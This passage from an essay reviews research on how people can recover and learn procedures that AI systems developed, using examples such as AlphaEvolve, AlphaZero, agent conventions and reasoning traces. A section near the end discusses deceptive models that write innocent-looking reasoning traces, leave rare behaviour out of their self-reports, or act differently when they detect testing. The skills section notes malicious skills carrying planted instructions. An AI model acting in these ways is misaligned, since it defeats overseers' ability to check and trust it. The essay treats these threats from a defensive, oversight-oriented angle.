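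The model could not solve 19 of the tasks either alone or with the human-curated skills. With the refined skills, it succeeded on 30.5 percent of attempts at these tasks. Trial and error evidently supplied something missing from the human instructions, but not necessarily something no person knew, since a programmer who spent an afternoon on the same task might well have written a similar script. Human-curated skills still did better on 21 of 83 tasks in *SkillEvolver* (2026), which tested an earlier method of the same kind. Those tasks typically depended on a specialised notation or convention.

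Skill files can remain useful after the model that wrote them is gone. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) took a library derived from GPT-4o's work and gave it unchanged to several other models. With it, one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 98.5 percent of the ALFWorld tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), one agent's skills raised another agent's success rate from 37 to 52 percent, compared with 48 percent when the second agent used human-written skills.

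Some of a skill's benefit still depends on the model that uses it. In *SkillCommit* (2026), the same model gained 26 points from skills written by a related model and 21 from skills written by GPT-5.4. *EASE* (2026) also notes that a transferred skill's effectiveness may depend on the model using it. Language models resemble one another more than they resemble people, so a file that works for a second model may leave out things a person needs.

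A person could easily follow many of these files. One skill that Chalef and colleagues reproduce has eight steps for cooling an item and putting it away, starting with going to where the item is. A successor would find it harder to decide which of several thousand such files to trust. The Zep service helps by using only attempts with verified outcomes, linking parts of each skill to the events that support them, and keeping old versions. By default, however, agents receive copies without these links, so an organisation that saved only those copies would lose the part most useful to a human reader.

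Rejected versions are worth keeping too. *SkillCommit* tracked one group of skills through 17 accepted revisions and 17 rejected ones. A successor could use the rejected revisions to avoid pursuing every approach at once, as the Soviet bomb designers did with the papers from Fuchs.

A skill may also be harmful. Chalef and colleagues cite a study that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. Their service can approve a new skill without human involvement. People who take over a library would need to check it for planted instructions as well as unintentional mistakes.

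### Code and the reasons behind it

The data-centre formula was attractive partly because it was readable code. The main alternative, deep reinforcement learning, would have put the scheduling policy in a neural network. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred code because it performed better and because engineers could interpret and debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. They give no figures for the difference in performance, so it is hard to tell how much performance Google would have had to give up for readability if the neural network had done better.

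The formula was an AI-originated practice only briefly, until an engineer worked through it. Anyone who can do fractions can now score a machine by hand, though not fast enough to run a data centre. Borg could keep using the formula even if AlphaEvolve disappeared.

However, the formula doesn't explain why it works. AlphaEvolve fitted it to Google's mix of jobs and machines, and the evidence that it works comes from simulations and later measurements. If that mix changed, someone who took over only the formula could not tell whether it was still good. They would also need the simulator and its test data.

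Some generated code is much harder to read. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of a language model by 32 percent by editing the intermediate code that a compiler produces, which developers don't normally edit by hand. Human experts then confirmed that the new version was correct for all possible inputs. Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the system was announced, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. The circuit will keep working without AlphaEvolve, but people can't learn how to design the next one just by owning the chip.

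### Conventions between agents

When many agents work together, part of a procedure can lie in what they expect of one another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the best-known experiment on this, described in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They created groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model, and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could see its own last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

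With each of the four models tested, all the agents in a group came to use the same letter. This took at most about 15 rounds per agent, except with the oldest model, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no measurable preference at the start. The researchers traced how this happened in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. In their example, an agent running on Llama 3.1 chose M about 51 percent of the time in its first round, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After trying M, then Q, and failing both times, an agent went back to M in 85 percent of cases, but after failing with Q, then M, it went back to Q in only 45 percent. Differences of this kind pushed whole groups towards M. Testing the agents one at a time before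 their first round would have missed this bias.

The researchers also tried to overturn a settled convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that any of this was spontaneous. They argue that the simulation's rules favour a word once it has succeeded, and that the models may be repeating published research. When they described the game to a range of models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move.

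The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models believed they were playing a single partner. If every pair had simply kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. This is a good answer on how groups reach agreement. The critics may still be right that the models drew on what they had read about such games, but the models could not have learned from any published paper which letter a particular group would choose.

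A successor could learn the letter in a second, but noticing that there was a convention at all would be harder. The convention existed only in the agents' short memories, and clearing them would erase it. A new group running on the same model would probably come to favour the same letters, while a group running on a different model might favour others.

A richer convention would be harder to inherit. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) paired two agents to treat a fictional alien. One could see the symptoms and the other had the treatment manual. Each character they sent used up a second of the available time. When time was short and the agents could talk between rounds about how to improve, they developed terse codes. In one, the message "@L12gA" meant playing a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting on the left, then letting it fade.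 Most attempts under tight time limits still failed.

The team then replaced one agent with a newcomer that could read up to ten earlier rounds of messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. A person who inherits an AI system's logs but not its notes is in a similar position.

Newcomers did better the more rounds they had read, though the results varied widely. With one GPT-5.4 code, the success rate rose from 85 percent of rounds for the original pair to 97 percent for a pair with a newcomer. With one Opus 4.7 code, it fell from 94 to 55 percent. Newcomers could often work out terms built from recognisable parts, such as "12s" for 12 seconds. They could not work out arbitrary labels such as "P7", however much history they had read, and had to ask their partner.

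If an organisation shuts down the whole system, no agent is left to explain what the messages meant. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that most people would struggle to decode such messages without a lot of time and context. The discussions between rounds would help most, because the agents defined their terms there. An organisation that deleted those discussions as idle chatter would lose the definitions.

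### Surroundings that have adapted

Over time, other people and systems adjust to how an AI system behaves. Direct evidence on this is scarce, but the river agency example suggests how it might happen. After twelve years of smaller floods, farmers plant closer to the water, a town builds on land that used to flood, and a treatment plant times its work to the gates' usual pattern. These changes are outside the AI system, so they would remain if the model were replaced. The new operators would have to account for them, because a gate schedule that was acceptable twelve years ago might now flood a school.

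The information they need would be scattered among planning offices, farms and the treatment plant. People there might not know they were relying on the system, much as the Fogbank workers didn't know they were relying on an impurity.

### What is already in use

Experiments show that AI systems can develop procedures nobody gave them, and a few are now used outside the laboratory. One is the data-centre formula. Another is a warehouse routing method found by AlphaEvolve and used by the logistics company FM Logistic. The method returns some orders to the main pool to wait for a better-fitting route. According to Google DeepMind's 2026 progress report, it improved routing efficiency by 10.4 percent. Google Cloud reports that the method is now running in production in Poland.

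Such cases are still narrow. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares several AI-driven systems for designing computing infrastructure and finds reported production use only for AlphaEvolve. In the data-centre case, people understood the surrounding software and had a clear measure of success. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run a job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

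An agency that has run for years on procedures of this kind, with nobody left who understands them, is hypothetical. Such an agency is most plausible where a computer can score the work. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic test, and Tao and colleagues say that their method applies only where an automatic check can reliably reward success. A computer could score flood damage in a simulator, but probably not a decision about how to treat a family whose farm has flooded.

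### What the law requires people to record

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed rules on record-keeping. Most of them apply to *high-risk* systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. It isn't obvious whether flood gates would count.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The new dates take effect only once both institutions formally adopt them, so providers can confirm their deadline in the Official Journal. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They require developers to document how they trained and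 tested a model, which would not cover what an agent built on that model later works out at a customer's site.

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, the training data, testing, and relevant changes the provider makes later. This mostly describes the system as built. A procedure the system developed in use would appear only if someone at the provider noticed it and wrote it up.

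The Act allows for systems that go on learning after sale. A provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and changes that fit the description don't trigger a new assessment. For the river system, the provider might write that gate timings will adapt within certain limits. That wording would not oblige anyone to record what the timings became, or why. It is also unclear whether an agent's growing file of notes would count as learning in this sense.

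Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. A log could show that gate four opened at 3:10 a.m. without showing the rule behind the decision. People might still infer the rule from enough examples, but the minimum storage period for logs is generally six months, whereas providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Unless another law or the system's purpose called for longer, the river agency could lawfully have deleted eleven and a half of its twelve years of logs, including those from every major storm in that time.

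## Getting an AI system's procedure into a form people can read

Even with a working copy of the system, the river agency's engineers may not know what it does before a storm. To recover the procedure, they need to find it, state it, check that the statement matches what the system does, and check that a person can do the job by following it. Each of these steps can fail on its own. Suppose the engineers notice that the system opens gate four early in some storms, and write down "open gate four when heavy rain is forecast". The sentence may be false because the system is responding to wet ground upstream, not to the forecast. Or it may be true but of little use to an operator, who also needs to know how early and how far to open the gate.

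Much of the measured evidence comes from chess, where computers have long played better than people and anyone can check a proposed move against a strong program.

### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that people lacked, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), appeared as a preprint.

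Schut and colleagues picture human knowledge, $H$, and machine knowledge, $M$, as overlapping circles. The overlap, $M \cap H$, seems to be large. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that they could read many human chess concepts accurately from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues looked for the knowledge that only the machine has, $M - H$. Their best-known example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

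The overlap may be smallest in the parts of a network that contribute most to its playing strength. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers. In the deeper layers, which drive its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65 percent.

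To choose a move, AlphaZero searches possible continuations and settles on one line of play. For each position in that line, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on these activations, so that the weighted sum is the position's score for the concept. They looked for weights that made AlphaZero's chosen line score at least as high as a line it had rejected.

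Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activations at step $t$ of the chosen line, $z_t^{-}$ the activations at the same step of the rejected line, and $v$ the list of weights, or *concept vector*. The search is

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. The quantity $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, which leaves a *sparse* vector that uses only the activations needed to tell the lines apart. If a layer had three activations, equal to (4, 7, 2) throughout the chosen line and (4, 3, 2) throughout the rejected one, only the second would be worth any weight. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints as written, so a working version presumably also demands some minimum gap.)

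Real layers have up to 16,384 activations, and a single pair of lines would leave far too many possible vectors, so the team added rejected lines that branched off at later moves to get more constraints. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training seemed more likely to be complex.

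### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the vectors this search produces represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. The team first tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's example positions. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

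Next came a novelty score. The team collected activations from AlphaZero's own games and from grandmasters' games, and reduced each collection to a set of building-block vectors. They then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from $k$ blocks of either kind. With $u_i^{h}$ for the blocks from human games and $u_i^{a}$ for those from AlphaZero's games, the score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

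The first term is the error left after the best reconstruction from human games, and the second is the same error for AlphaZero's games. A positive score means AlphaZero's games account for the concept better. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates remained.

The two filters only approximate whether people could learn a concept and whether it is new to them. A student that is an earlier version of the teacher probably learns from it more easily than a person would, and some grandmasters may already have had a concept that is rare in grandmasters' games.

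### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles built on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
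|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last figure as 44 percent. Either way, the fourth grandmaster's improvement amounts to one puzzle.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn at it, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, so White could later sacrifice its queen and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, White would be lost. Yet the detour looks like a waste of time, as the later steps of cassava processing do. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

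Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call this gain statistically significant. Their counts support that but imply a margin of error at least twice the one they report.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The student networks had a comparison group that studied random positions, but the grandmasters did not. They may have learned only that the answer to these puzzles tends to be strange, and looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and reply that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. That may be so, but a few more grandmasters studying random AlphaZero positions would have been better evidence. (There aren't many world champions to recruit.)

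Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure. It is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is the much stronger player, but a person can choose the same move for a different reason, and a good alternative counts as a mistake. The grandmasters matched AlphaZero on 13 of 52 puzzles before any teaching, so people could already find at least some of these moves.

The method finds concepts in the network and helps people act on them, but it never produces a written description. Schut and colleagues offer their own summaries of a few concepts and warn that these may not capture them fully. In the preprint, they also checked that strengthening a concept vector inside the network changed its play, which is some evidence that the vectors affect AlphaZero's decisions. A successor could perhaps take over a practice through examples alone, much as a chess pupil learns from themed puzzles.

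### Asking the system to teach

People can question a language model about what it knows, which they could not do with AlphaZero. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this to teach people what models know. In a long conversation, the model would estimate what the learner understands, choose problems slightly beyond what she could solve alone, and adjust its explanations. It would then write a summary that other people could check. The learner would pass if she could predict what the model will do in new cases. At the river agency, an engineer might predict the gate settings for ten storms she had not seen before.

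No experiment has tested this proposal, and the paper openly acknowledges its weak points. Models often struggle to explain why they do well at one thing and badly at another, just as a fluent speaker has trouble explaining the grammar of her own language.

There is some evidence that models can describe their own decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make decisions on behalf of 100 fictional characters, for example choosing a flat for Macbeth. The researchers randomly set how much each character cared about five attributes, such as ceiling height. The model saw examples of the characters' choices but not these weights. When the researchers asked how heavily it was weighing each attribute, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices implied. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version without the training, so the trained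 model was not just guessing what people usually want in a flat.

Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 and also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the system. That is encouraging, but the researchers could write accurate examples because they had chosen the weights. The river agency would have to train its system on simpler cases where it already knew the answer, and hope that the system's reports about the gates would also be accurate.

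In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) devised a direct way to check a model's description. They taught Gemma, a small Google model, an invented word for each of seven styles of answer, such as very short or deliberately wrong ones. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, replaced the word with that description in a new prompt, and measured how much of the style this reproduced. The longer descriptions recovered 83 percent of the effect on average. For one style, which used the word "like" unusually often, the description recovered only 32 percent, even though the invented word produced the full effect.

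A description can also pass this test and still be useless to people. The researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 43 sentences to 16. The same request also worked on Gemini, a larger Google model. People would not guess that "lack" means "be brief", so anyone who extracts a procedure from an AI system should test the wording on people.

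### Putting a chess engine into words

If a system has no language, a second model can try to describe what it does. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had a language model write advice based on the chess engine Stockfish's best moves and its answers to the opponent's most likely replies. Thirty university students then played puzzles with this advice, with human-written advice from a chess manual, or with no advice. The score was the estimated chance of winning from the final position.

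| Advice | When the opponent plays the expected reply | When the opponent plays the reply the student handles worst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Written by a person | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Written by a model | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Best possible play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The advice helped in both conditions. When the opponent played as expected, the model's text closed more than half the gap to perfect play. In the harder test, where the researchers tried three replies at each turn and continued with the one that caused the student most trouble, it closed about a quarter of the gap, slightly less than the manual did. The difference between the two texts is small compared with the spread between students, so it may be due to chance. The drop between conditions is more instructive, because it shows that a written procedure can look good in the circumstances its author had in mind and leave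 people without guidance when something else happens.

Cui and colleagues also gave the advice to language models. In the harder test, OpenAI's o3 did better with the model-written text, while the students did better with the manual. An agency that chose its operating manual by testing drafts on an AI model might therefore pick one that is less useful to people.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected the two systems more closely. They gave a small language model access to the activations of Leela, a strong chess network, and trained it to explain positions. Over seven rounds of training, the language model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster on the same scale. Its explanations improved less. A larger model graded them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess ideas, lower than the grades for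 two leading general-purpose models, partly because the explanations referred to patterns that weren't on the board. The study did not include human learners.

In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, the new model chose a different move from Leela's 53.8 percent of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues welcome this as a sign that the model isn't just copying Leela's move and making up a reason. But it is a problem for anyone trying to recover Leela's own procedure, because the explanations describe the choices of a new model that learned from Leela, rather than Leela's own choices.

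### Reading reasoning traces

If the river system is a language model, it may have left twelve years of reasoning traces. People can safely read these like an operator's diary only if the traces are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect the computation that produced each decision.

Reasoning traces sometimes show how a model reached its answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined traces from a counting task. Among 80 correct answers on inputs beyond the models' usual capacity, 50 traces contained at least some of the counting. The other 30 contained none, so a reader could not have learned from them how the model got the answer. Some providers also release only a paraphrase of the trace, so readers don't see the original.

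Researchers disagree about when traces deserve more confidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint in the question and never mentioned it, but also work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do the task. If so, the river agency could have more confidence in its system's traces, since scheduling gates through a three-day storm probably takes many intermediate steps. However, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared when a model had internally settled on an answer with when the answer appeared in its trace. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two agreed on only 61.9 percent of steps. Agreement tended to be lower where writing out the reasoning helped most.

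These findings may be compatible. A model might need the first half of its trace to reach an answer and then fill the second half with steps that no longer affect it. If so, a successor would need to know which half she was reading. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends altering the trace to see whether the answer changes, and treating the trace as weak evidence if it doesn't. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) finds systematic differences between the model's internal states behind faithful and unfaithful traces, so access to those states may allow another check. Both checks require a running copy of the model, so an archive of text isn't enough.

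People can't rely on a model to tell them whether its trace shaped its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models' reasoning influenced their answers but that the models failed to acknowledge this when asked. Even a faithful trace can contain bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) documents models that reach correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid working. An engineer who copied such working into a manual would teach operators a method that doesn't work.

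### Fitting simpler rules

The agency could also study the system's decisions rather than what it writes. Engineers would run it on thousands of storms, record its decisions, and look for a short set of rules that predicts them.

People can use rules that they could not have found themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues in which volunteers could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases once they were given a definition that a program had learned. This program was built to produce logical rules, so its output was readable from the start. Extracting rules from a neural network, which has none written down, is harder, and recent research doesn't seem to offer a good measurement of how well people do a job using rules extracted this way.

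The chess study by Cui and colleagues illustrates what can go wrong. Before turning the engine's strategy into prose, they wrote it as a branching list: play this move, and if the opponent answers in one of these three ways, play that. Given this list, o3 scored 0.851 out of a possible 0.877, so the list contained nearly everything it needed. A weaker model with the same list scored only 0.602. The list also grew exponentially as the researchers included more replies. With six replies at each turn, some lists were too long for o3 to take in at once, even though they covered only short puzzles.

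A general rule would be shorter, but somebody would have to decide which exceptions to leave out. For river gates, those would most likely be the exceptions for rare storms, which contribute few examples but may be where the system's procedure matters most.

### Tracing the computation

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a network computes by examining its activations and often altering them to see what changes. The AlphaZero study was an example. In language models, much of this work deals with *features*, patterns of activation that tend to appear with a particular kind of input, such as the names of cities.

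Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in plain English. When Llama described its own features that were not in its training data, its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels. Reusing the label of the most similar known feature scored 58.5.

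The labels themselves were rough. The researchers also used each description to predict how strongly a feature would respond to different words. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.45 with the real responses, and the existing labels did no better, at 0.43. Performance was worse, at 0.32, for the small differences in activation between pairs of closely matched sentences. An engineer asking why the gates opened on Tuesday and stayed shut on Wednesday would care about those small differences.

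Recovering a procedure also takes much more than naming a feature, because the procedure may depend on thousands of features interacting over many steps. For now, these tools are probably more useful for checking a particular claim about a system, such as "it responds to wet ground upstream", than for describing its whole procedure.

### If people don't trust the system

An agency whose supplier has gone bankrupt can treat the system's account of itself like any other document of uncertain quality. But some agencies will want a function back because they think the system is unreliable or is pursuing something they did not ask for, and they would be relying on an account from the system they suspect. Research cited in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* found that models whose developers monitored their traces during training could produce innocent-looking traces while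 behaving harmfully. Kim and colleagues concede that teaching by conversation is poorly suited to deceptive models, and that direct inspection may be better where the stakes are high.

People can test an AI system's account of its procedure without trusting the system. The engineers can run the system on storms that nobody mentioned to it and see whether the account predicts what it does. They can also switch the system off and have operators run a simulated river from the written procedure alone. If damage stays low, the procedure works in the simulator, whatever the motives behind it. These tests work well when the procedure is short, like the four-term formula that Google's engineers could check without trusting AlphaEvolve.

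It is weaker for a long procedure in a complicated setting, because tests cover only the conditions the testers thought to include. The students in the chess study looked much better until the opponent started choosing awkward replies. A deceptive system could, in principle, describe its ordinary behaviour accurately and omit what it does in one rare kind of storm. It might also behave differently if it could tell when it was being tested, so it would help if the engineers used recorded data that look exactly like live readings.

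Matching behaviour doesn't establish the reason for it either. If the ground upstream is wet every spring, "open early in spring" and "open early when the ground is wet" will agree for years, then give different results in the first dry April. The weapons designers had this problem because several of their codes could fit the same test result. The engineers have an advantage here because they can give the system artificial data for a dry April and see what it does.

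The measure of success may also be incomplete. If the simulator doesn't count damage to a village outside the agency's boundary, a procedure that floods the village can pass every test. People who read the procedure might notice the flooding if they look for what the score leaves out and don't just confirm that it is high.

Kim and colleagues suggest questioning suspect models more toughly by altering a model's activations while asking it to explain the results. A dishonest model would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers made themselves. Kim and colleagues compare this to questioning a suspect whose claims the police can immediately check against physical evidence. The idea is plausible, but they have not yet tried it.

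### Questioning a machine and questioning a retired expert

Engineers can study an AI system more thoroughly than they can question a retired operator, who gets tired, misremembers, and can't show what she would have done in the flood of 2031 if the rain had started two hours later. They can make a hundred copies of the system, give each the same storm with one reading changed, and repeat the exercise every night for a year. They can also measure its internal activations.

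This would have helped with a problem like Fogbank's unnoticed impurity. If an AI system had been adjusting the process in response to some reading, engineers could have found out which one by varying the readings in turn. But if none of its instruments measured the impurity, testing the system would not have revealed it. Tests can show only what the system responds to, and a practice may work partly because of the materials or the river.

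A human expert is better than an AI system at noticing that a learner has misunderstood, since she was once a beginner. People can also certainly carry out her procedure, whereas a readable account of an AI system's procedure may still describe one that no person can carry out.

All the machine's advantages depend on somebody having kept it. To rerun a decision, the agency needs the weights, the software that runs them, the system's notes as they were at the time, and the readings it received. A copy loaded with today's notes may not do what the system did five years ago. A newer model can't fully replace a lost one, either. In the experiments on Llama's features, Llama and the models most closely related to it gave the best descriptions overall. On whole activations rather than single features, Llama's own descriptions scored 50, a much larger model from the same family scored at most 34,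 and another company's model scored 21.

Schut and colleagues published the puzzles they used with the grandmasters, so anyone can study them. But AlphaZero and its games are proprietary, so only Google DeepMind can get new puzzles from it.

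## Whether people can learn and carry out what a machine discovered

Even if the river agency's engineers write the gate procedure down correctly, the operators still have to learn it, follow it during a storm and teach it to their successors. The most direct evidence on whether people can do this comes from a laboratory experiment with a simple game and from professional Go, where players have studied with stronger programs for almost ten years.

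### A strategy people could copy but rarely found

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, recruited 1,155 people online to play a game on small networks. Each network had 12 points joined by 30 one-way links, and each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. Players made ten moves and could see only the links leading out of the point they had reached. The best links on the starting level were worth 200. The 400-point links were all on a higher level, and players had to take at least three −50 links to get there.

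A player who always took the best immediate reward could score at most 10 × 200 = 2,000. A player who accepted three losses and then took seven of the largest rewards scored

$$3\times(-50)+7\times 400=2{,}650$$

Hardly anyone tried this unprompted. One participant wrote that picking the negative options "makes no sense, after all".

The researchers also trained small neural networks to play the game by reinforcement learning. Like the people, these machine players saw only the next links, but in about five minutes each trained on at least 1,000 of the game's networks, while a person got through six. The machine players also began by taking the best immediate reward and found the better strategy only later in training.

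The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation, and every later player was human. From the second generation on, participants saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. They watched that player solve a network, repeated the moves, then tried the same network alone. After four rounds, they solved four new networks for the next generation to study. Nobody met the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

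In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 found the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. All 15 mixed populations learned it from the machines, and nine still had it in the last generation, when neither the learners nor their teachers had ever watched a machine play.

Nine out of 15 is a generous count, because a population qualified if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points. Most learners scored below that average. In the mixed populations, people averaged about 1,890 points in the generation that learned from the machines and about 1,810 in the last generation. In the human-only populations, people averaged about 1,480 and 1,590 in the same generations. About 40 percent of the learners in mixed populations described the strategy in writing, compared with 2 percent in human-only populations.

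Strictly speaking, the strategy did not originate with an AI. The researchers already knew it, because they had designed the networks so that it would win. The experiment is still a fair test of whether people can learn from a machine something they would almost never find alone.

### How the researchers made it learnable

Brinkmann and colleagues needed a strategy that people would not find on their own but could learn, and it took them ten rounds of pilot studies to get one. In the earliest version, participants could not repeat the strategy even after seeing it. The researchers then added written instructions, but only four out of ten people could reproduce the strategy, either in play or in words. Making the text more prominent didn't noticeably help. When they simplified the game, most people learned the strategy, but some also found it without help. In a later version, three out of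 ten people understood the strategy but still struggled to carry it out.

Much of the difficulty came from the need to be exact. Some versions required exactly three large losses, and participants struggled to learn this in the time they had. The final version required only the simple rule of taking a loss whenever one was offered. The researchers concluded that strategies with long, exact sequences of actions were too complex for their participants to learn and pass on.

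The experiment therefore shows that machine discoveries of the right difficulty exist, but not how common they are, since the researchers kept adjusting the game until they had one. The pilots may also understate people's ability to learn such discoveries. A typical session of the final experiment lasted under 14 minutes, while an operator at the river agency would have months to learn.

### Which discoveries people can keep

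Brinkmann and colleagues' account centers on the distinction between how hard a strategy is to discover and how hard it is to transmit. If a strategy is easy to discover, people don't need a machine to find it, and can find it again if they forget it. If it is hard to discover but fairly easy to transmit, people can learn it from a machine and keep using it without the machine. If it is too hard to transmit, people can benefit from it only while they have the machine.

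They explored this by simulating the same five generations. Each simulated player used a random, a greedy or an optimal strategy, which earned average rewards of 600, 1,400 and 2,200 respectively. The machines were 1,000 times more likely than the people to find the optimal strategy on any exploratory attempt. Learners copied the strategy they saw with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied between 70 and 100 percent.

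For example, suppose a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the optimal strategy on each exploratory attempt. Players in the first generation make about three attempts each, so eight people together have roughly a 0.2 percent chance of finding it. Three machines, with a 1 in 10 chance per attempt, have about a 60 percent chance. After that, whether the strategy persists depends on copying. Having machines at the start made a lasting difference when people's chance of discovery was between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 and copying was reasonably reliable.

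Learners also had to know whom to copy. When simulated learners chose a teacher at random instead of the one with the highest score, their populations almost never kept the machines' strategy. Operators at the river agency could have trouble telling whom to copy. Players in the experiment saw an average score after a few minutes, but serious storms may be years apart, and an operator with a good record may only have had good weather.

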